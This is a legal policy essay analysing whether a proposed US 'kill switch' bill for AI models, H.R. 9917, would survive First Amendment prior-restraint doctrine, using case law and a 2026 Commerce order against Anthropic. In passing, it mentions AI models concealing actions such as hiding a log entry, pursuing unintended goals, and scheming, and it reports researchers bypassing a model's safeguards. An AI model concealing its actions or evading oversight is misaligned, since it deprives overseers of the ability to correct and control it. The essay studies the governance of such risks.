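A shutdown order would be most vulnerable to a prior restraint challenge in its first days. According to Justia, the doctrine essentially limits restraints imposed before a court has finally decided that the speech is unprotected. It applies to temporary restraining orders and preliminary injunctions, but not to a permanent injunction that follows such a decision. The Secretary of Homeland Security's order would take effect before any court ruling, so a lot depends on how soon a judge would hear the case.

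### The timetable in H.R. 9917

When Representative Lieu introduced the bill, he said the government needed "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The process in the U.S. House of Representatives bill has four steps:

1. The Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred and issues the order. The bill does not require a hearing first.
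2. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime.
3. The Secretary has five days from that request to decide. If the Secretary does not answer, the silence counts as a refusal.
4. The company has 60 days from the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026. If the letter had been an order under H.R. 9917, Anthropic would have had until Sunday afternoon to ask for reconsideration. If it had used all of that time, the Secretary would have had until Friday, June 19 to answer. The deadline for going to court would have been August 11.

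A company could probably sue on the first day, because the bill does not require it to ask for reconsideration first. But the D.C. Circuit generally treats a lawsuit as premature if the same party has a request for reconsideration pending with the agency, so petitioning the Secretary might delay the company's suit by a week. The company could also ask the court to suspend the order, but in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, and then took more than five months to rule.

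Defying the order would be expensive. At the maximum penalty of $20 million a day, a company that refused for the seven days it could take to get the Secretary's answer would owe $140 million. After 25 days it would owe $500 million, which equals the revenue threshold for being covered by the bill. If the court took five months to rule, the total would be about $3 billion.

The actual penalty might be much lower, since the Secretary must first hold a hearing and consider the company's good faith. The company could also argue at the hearing that the order was unconstitutional and that it had no duty to obey. The bill does not specify whether this would be a defense. Few boards would risk $140 million on that argument, so most companies would obey and then sue.

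### The *Freedman* safeguards

Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore theater owner, took the opposite course and showed a film without submitting it to Maryland's censors, although the state conceded that it would have licensed the film. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1965 because the censorship procedure was inadequate. It held that the censor had to approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and had to prove that the film was unprotected. Any restraint before the court's decision could only preserve the status quo, and the decision had to come promptly. The Court was troubled that in an earlier Maryland case, a film's distributor had waited four months for a first ruling and six months to win on appeal.

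| Stage | H.R. 9917 | *Freedman* |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the restraint | The Secretary acts alone, after consulting two other officials | An official may act first, but only briefly |
| First review | The Secretary reconsiders within five days, and silence is a refusal | A judge, not the censor, has the final decision |
| Going to court | The company must file within 60 days | The government must file promptly |
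| Burden of proof | Not stated; a company challenging an agency's order normally has to show that it is unlawful | On the government |
| Court's decision | No deadline | Prompt |

The bill's strongest point is the deadline it sets for the Secretary. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), the Court faulted a licensing law for adult businesses because it put no effective limit on how long officials could take to decide. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary could not keep a company waiting indefinitely, because silence past the deadline counts as a refusal, which the company can challenge in court.

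The lack of a hearing is a more serious weakness. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), officials got an injunction against a protest meeting without notifying the organizers. The Supreme Court held that people under a restraint must usually get notice and a chance to answer, according to Justia. The Secretary would have a good reason not to wait for a hearing if an AI agent were attacking a power grid, but a much weaker one if the order concerned something a model had concealed a month earlier.

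The Court in *Freedman* also assumed that the film had not yet opened, so preserving the status quo meant keeping it off the screen for a few more days. If millions of people already use a model, shutting it down changes the status quo. A court that took the comparison seriously might allow only a very short interruption before hearing from both sides.

The government's best argument that the company must be the one to sue comes from *FW/PBS* itself. Three justices, short of a majority, thought Dallas did not have to start the lawsuit or bear the burden of proof, because its officials did not judge the content of any speech and the businesses had a strong incentive to sue. A film distributor might give up on one film rather than hire a lawyer, but a company with $500 million in revenue from AI would almost certainly fight for its main product. But the argument works only if the official ordering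 the shutdown has no interest in what the model writes.

### Park permits and *Thomas*

In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court went further for permits unrelated to content. Chicago required a permit for park events with more than fifty people. Campaigners for legal marijuana, who had received some permits and been refused others, argued that the city had to follow *Freedman* and go to court whenever it refused one. The Court unanimously disagreed, because Chicago's officials considered factors such as damage to the park and conflicting bookings, not what anyone planned to say.

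A government lawyer would argue that the Secretary is more like Chicago's park officials than Maryland's film censors, because an order after a break-in at another company would depend on what the model did to that company's computers, not on an opinion it expressed. If a court agreed, the missing deadline for judicial review would matter much less. The Court took a similar position in *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts D-4* (2004), where, according to Justia, an adult business was not entitled to unusually fast court decisions when its license depended on "neutral and nondiscretionary criteria".

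But H.R. 9917 gives the Secretary a lot of discretion, and *Thomas* still requires standards clear enough to guide officials and let a court review their decisions. The Chicago ordinance in *Thomas* listed the grounds for refusing a permit and made officials explain a refusal in writing. H.R. 9917's loss-of-control clause covers any unintended goal. The Secretary must report to Congress on each order, but the bill does not expressly require a written explanation to the company. A developer could therefore lose on *Freedman* and still have a good argument under *Thomas*.

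A full shutdown also restrains more than the permit rule in *Thomas* did. Mark and Scher read *Thomas* as excusing rules that are content-neutral and limit only the time, place and manner of speech. If Chicago refused a permit for Saturday, the campaigners could apply for Sunday or another park. After a full shutdown, the developer may not run the model at any time or place. *Thomas* fits a temporary slowdown or the suspension of one capability better than it fits an open-ended shutdown.

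### The argument from licensing

Mark and Scher think the government could restrict public access to dangerous models even if the First Amendment protects what the models write. They consider a licensing system, which they call an administrative prior restraint, that would require a company to get government approval before training a model, publishing its weights or selling access to it. They argue that this is "far from censorship", because a developer would know the standards in advance and could satisfy them. The safety tests would look for dangerous conduct, such as power-seeking and scheming, and would not suppress opinions.

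They contrast this with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that responds with a request to change the subject when users bring up the Tiananmen Square protests. They think preventing a model from explaining how to build a biological weapon is closer to banning conduct. *Chiles*, the conversion therapy decision, makes that comparison harder to rely on, and they accept that courts might treat such instructions as speech.

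The argument from licensing supports shutdown orders only in part. A licensing agency announces its rules and applies them to every company, usually before anyone depends on the product. An order under H.R. 9917 would single out one company after an incident and interrupt people's work. The company could not have protected itself from the order by getting approval beforehand.

On the other hand, the Secretary would have evidence that a licensing agency often lacks, because something would already have gone wrong. A licensing agency might block a harmless model based on a prediction. Shutdown orders would also affect far fewer models, so a court might well see a narrowly drafted power to order shutdowns as less of a threat to speech than a general licensing system.

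### The emergency exception

If a court classified the order as a classic prior restraint, the government would need an exception. The best-known one comes from Chief Justice Hughes's remark in *Near* that the government could block publication of the sailing dates of troopships. The remark was not necessary to the decision, but lawyers have relied on it ever since.

In the Pentagon Papers case, the government failed to meet this standard by six votes to three. Every justice wrote separately, so the case produced no agreed test. Courts and commentators usually quote Justice Stewart's version, which requires direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Justice William Brennan would have refused even a temporary order without proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like endangering a ship already at sea. Justice Byron White did not endorse any specific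 wording. By Justia's count, at least five justices accepted that a prior restraint could sometimes be constitutional.

The government came closest to using the exception successfully in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The magazine planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". The judge who blocked publication reasoned that a hydrogen bomb could end free speech by killing the people who speak. Mark and Scher call this the only case in which a court directly addressed information that the law treats as secret from the moment somebody creates it. They conclude that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint because of a speculative risk, even an existential one.

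H.R. 9917 partly avoids speculation because an incident must already have occurred. But Stewart's test concerns what will happen if the speech continues, and a past incident may be little evidence of that. If a model caused ten deaths through a software flaw that its developer fixed the next morning, the Secretary could still order a shutdown under the bill, but the government could not show that further harm was certain or immediate. If a model were instead about to attack a hospital's network for the first time, the government might satisfy Stewart's test but have no covered incident to justify an order.

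A shutdown to stop a continuing attack would be the easiest to justify under both standards. A shutdown for concealment would be much harder to justify, since a model that hid a log entry might never harm anybody. The government could argue that concealment is a warning sign of worse behavior, and many AI safety researchers would agree, but that danger is much less immediate than a threat to a troopship at sea.

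### Cutting off the phones

Officials have ordered the shutdown of general communications before. On August 11, 2011, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) turned off mobile phone service at several underground stations in downtown San Francisco for about three hours. It wanted to stop protesters from organizing a demonstration over a fatal shooting by one of its police officers. The shutdown also kept ordinary passengers from calling home or dialing 911.

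No court appears to have ruled on whether BART violated the First Amendment. The shutdown would have been difficult to defend because the agency was trying to prevent people from communicating about a protest. An order to stop an AI agent's attack would have a better justification, but it could raise the same problem of scope, since shutting off a whole network affects everyone on it, whatever the reason.

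California responded in 2013 with a law that generally requires a court order before a government agency interrupts phone service to protect public safety or prevent a crime. The judge must find a serious and immediate danger and keep the interruption narrow. If someone's life is in immediate danger and there is no time to find a judge, officials may act first, but they normally have to apply to the court within six hours. H.R. 9917 instead leaves it to the company to appeal, within 48 hours, to the official who issued the order.

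The federal government has a procedure for shutting down mobile networks in an emergency, for instance when a bomber might use a phone as a detonator. The Electronic Privacy Information Center requested a copy after the BART shutdown, and the Department of Homeland Security refused to release most of it. A trial judge ordered disclosure, but the D.C. Circuit reversed in *EPIC v. DHS* (2015). It held that publication could reasonably be expected to endanger lives, and sent the case back to determine whether the department could release parts of the document.

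*EPIC v. DHS* was about public records and did not decide whether the government may shut down a network. It is relevant to AI mainly because the same department would issue orders under H.R. 9917 and the same court would review them. The bill requires the department to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI, so at least part of the procedure would be public. But if the department wanted to keep the evidence for a particular order secret, it could cite the court's concern for safety in *EPIC*.

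### The June 2026 export controls

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic is the closest a government has come to shutting down an AI model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The June 12 order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, which led Anthropic to cut off access for everyone.

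The order was an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it now needs a license to export something. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. But the letter applied to foreigners from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would assist.

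A deeper problem is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. Federal rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable never receives the weights or the source code. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the department traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) takes the bill as a sign that members thought existing law did not cover such access.

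Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the government's legal authority was plausible because the rules define technology to include information necessary to develop controlled items. Some of a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify as such information. Commerce could also have argued that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. The argument about cyberattack information would have made the order look more like a restraint on speech, because the controlled item would have been the model's writing.

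The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the result enabled a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but called for a fair statutory process.

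Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) counts 18 days of shutdown and blames them on the lack of a standard process with proportionate remedies. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time. That suggests a milder order, such as one to disable the capability until the filter was ready, might have been enough.

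The company also tested older and smaller models, and all of them could reproduce the single exploit demonstration that had concerned the government. If those tests were right, the order had the same weakness as the injunction in *Progressive*, which lost its purpose once a newspaper had published similar information. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), a case about news coverage before a murder trial, the Supreme Court asked whether a restraint would effectively prevent the danger and whether other measures might work. The June order would have been hard to defend on either point.

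Critics objected to the procedure even when they had no firm view of the danger. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the order unprecedented and noted that the government had not explained why it singled out Anthropic. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* described export control as "the fastest and least answerable instrument" available. Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the judicial review that agencies ordinarily face, although courts can still hear constitutional claims.

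One of Anthropic's customers challenged the order in court, but Anthropic was not a party to the case. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued on June 23 because its Canadian developers had lost access to Fable, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute, and that Fable and its outputs were "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects from government controls for reasons similar to those behind the First Amendment.

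Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after access returned. One of Legion's lawyers said the suit concerned whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question. Courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has already ended if it is likely to recur and always ends too quickly to litigate, but someone has to keep pursuing the case. Short shutdowns under H.R. 9917 could escape review in the same way.

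H.R. 9917 would at least give the government explicit authority from Congress to order a shutdown. Mark and Scher argue that courts would require such authority before letting an agency regulate AI capabilities broadly, because the Supreme Court now demands it for decisions of great economic or political importance. The bill names the official, the triggering incidents and the available measures. A company challenging an order would therefore argue less about whether Congress had granted the power and more about whether the Constitution allows it.

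### Who should hold the power

In October 2026, Frazier and Klaassen asked who, if anyone, should have "a license to kill AI". They described a public that was already alarmed. In a September poll, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. It is hard to decide who should have the power to order a shutdown without also deciding when they may use it. For example, a cabinet secretary who can act only on a narrow list of triggers might threaten speech less than a judge whose list is vague.

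The company that runs a model knows it best and can stop it fastest. If the company alone decides whether to shut it down, as under Senator Kennedy's proposal, the First Amendment objection nearly disappears. But the company loses money every hour the model is down and may not want to admit that it has lost control. Government officials have intelligence the company lacks and lose no revenue from a shutdown, but they may have political reasons to dislike the company, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

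Judges are more independent, but they cannot monitor AI systems and would depend on what others told them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed another check days before the June order. Rozenshtein reports that Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside experts had found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favoritism. An outside assessment would give a judge something to examine besides the official's word and the company's denial, though it might take too long in an emergency.

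The First Amendment allows Congress to divide the shutdown power between an official and a judge. Under *Freedman*, even a film censor could act first if a judge decided soon afterward. The same division would suit AI fairly well, because the official's speed matters most in the first hours and the judge's independence matters more as the shutdown continues.

### What would help an order survive

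The most valuable change to H.R. 9917 would be to make the government go to court. Congress could let the Secretary immediately issue an emergency order that expires after, say, three days unless the government has asked a judge to extend it. The government would have to prove that the incident occurred and that the danger continues. This would fix the bill's biggest departure from *Freedman* without delaying the response to an attack.

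The court would also need a deadline. In *Kingsley Books v. Brown* (1957), the Supreme Court upheld a New York law that allowed injunctions against obscene books and guaranteed a trial within one day and a decision within two days after the trial. An AI case would take longer, but Congress could require a first ruling within two weeks. Judges have occasionally supplied missing deadlines, as in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), where the Supreme Court read time limits into a customs law on obscene imports so that the law would be constitutional. The government should not count on a court doing the same for H.R. 9917, because a court would have much less basis for adding a deadline if Congress never indicates that it wanted a quick decision.

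The trigger should require a continuing or imminent danger as well as a past incident. That would bring the order closer to the emergency exception and give the Secretary a reason to end the shutdown once the company had fixed the problem. In the order, the Secretary should also explain the evidence and state what the company must do to restart the model. Anthropic's engineers could have begun work on the right filter sooner if the June letter had identified the technique that worried the government.

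Finally, Congress could require the Secretary to use the mildest measure that would work and to explain why anything less would fail. The bill's proportionality requirement partly does this, but an order could be proportionate to a serious incident and still stop far more speech than necessary. If one capability caused the danger, a judge would find it much easier to uphold an order that disabled only that capability than one that shut down the whole model.
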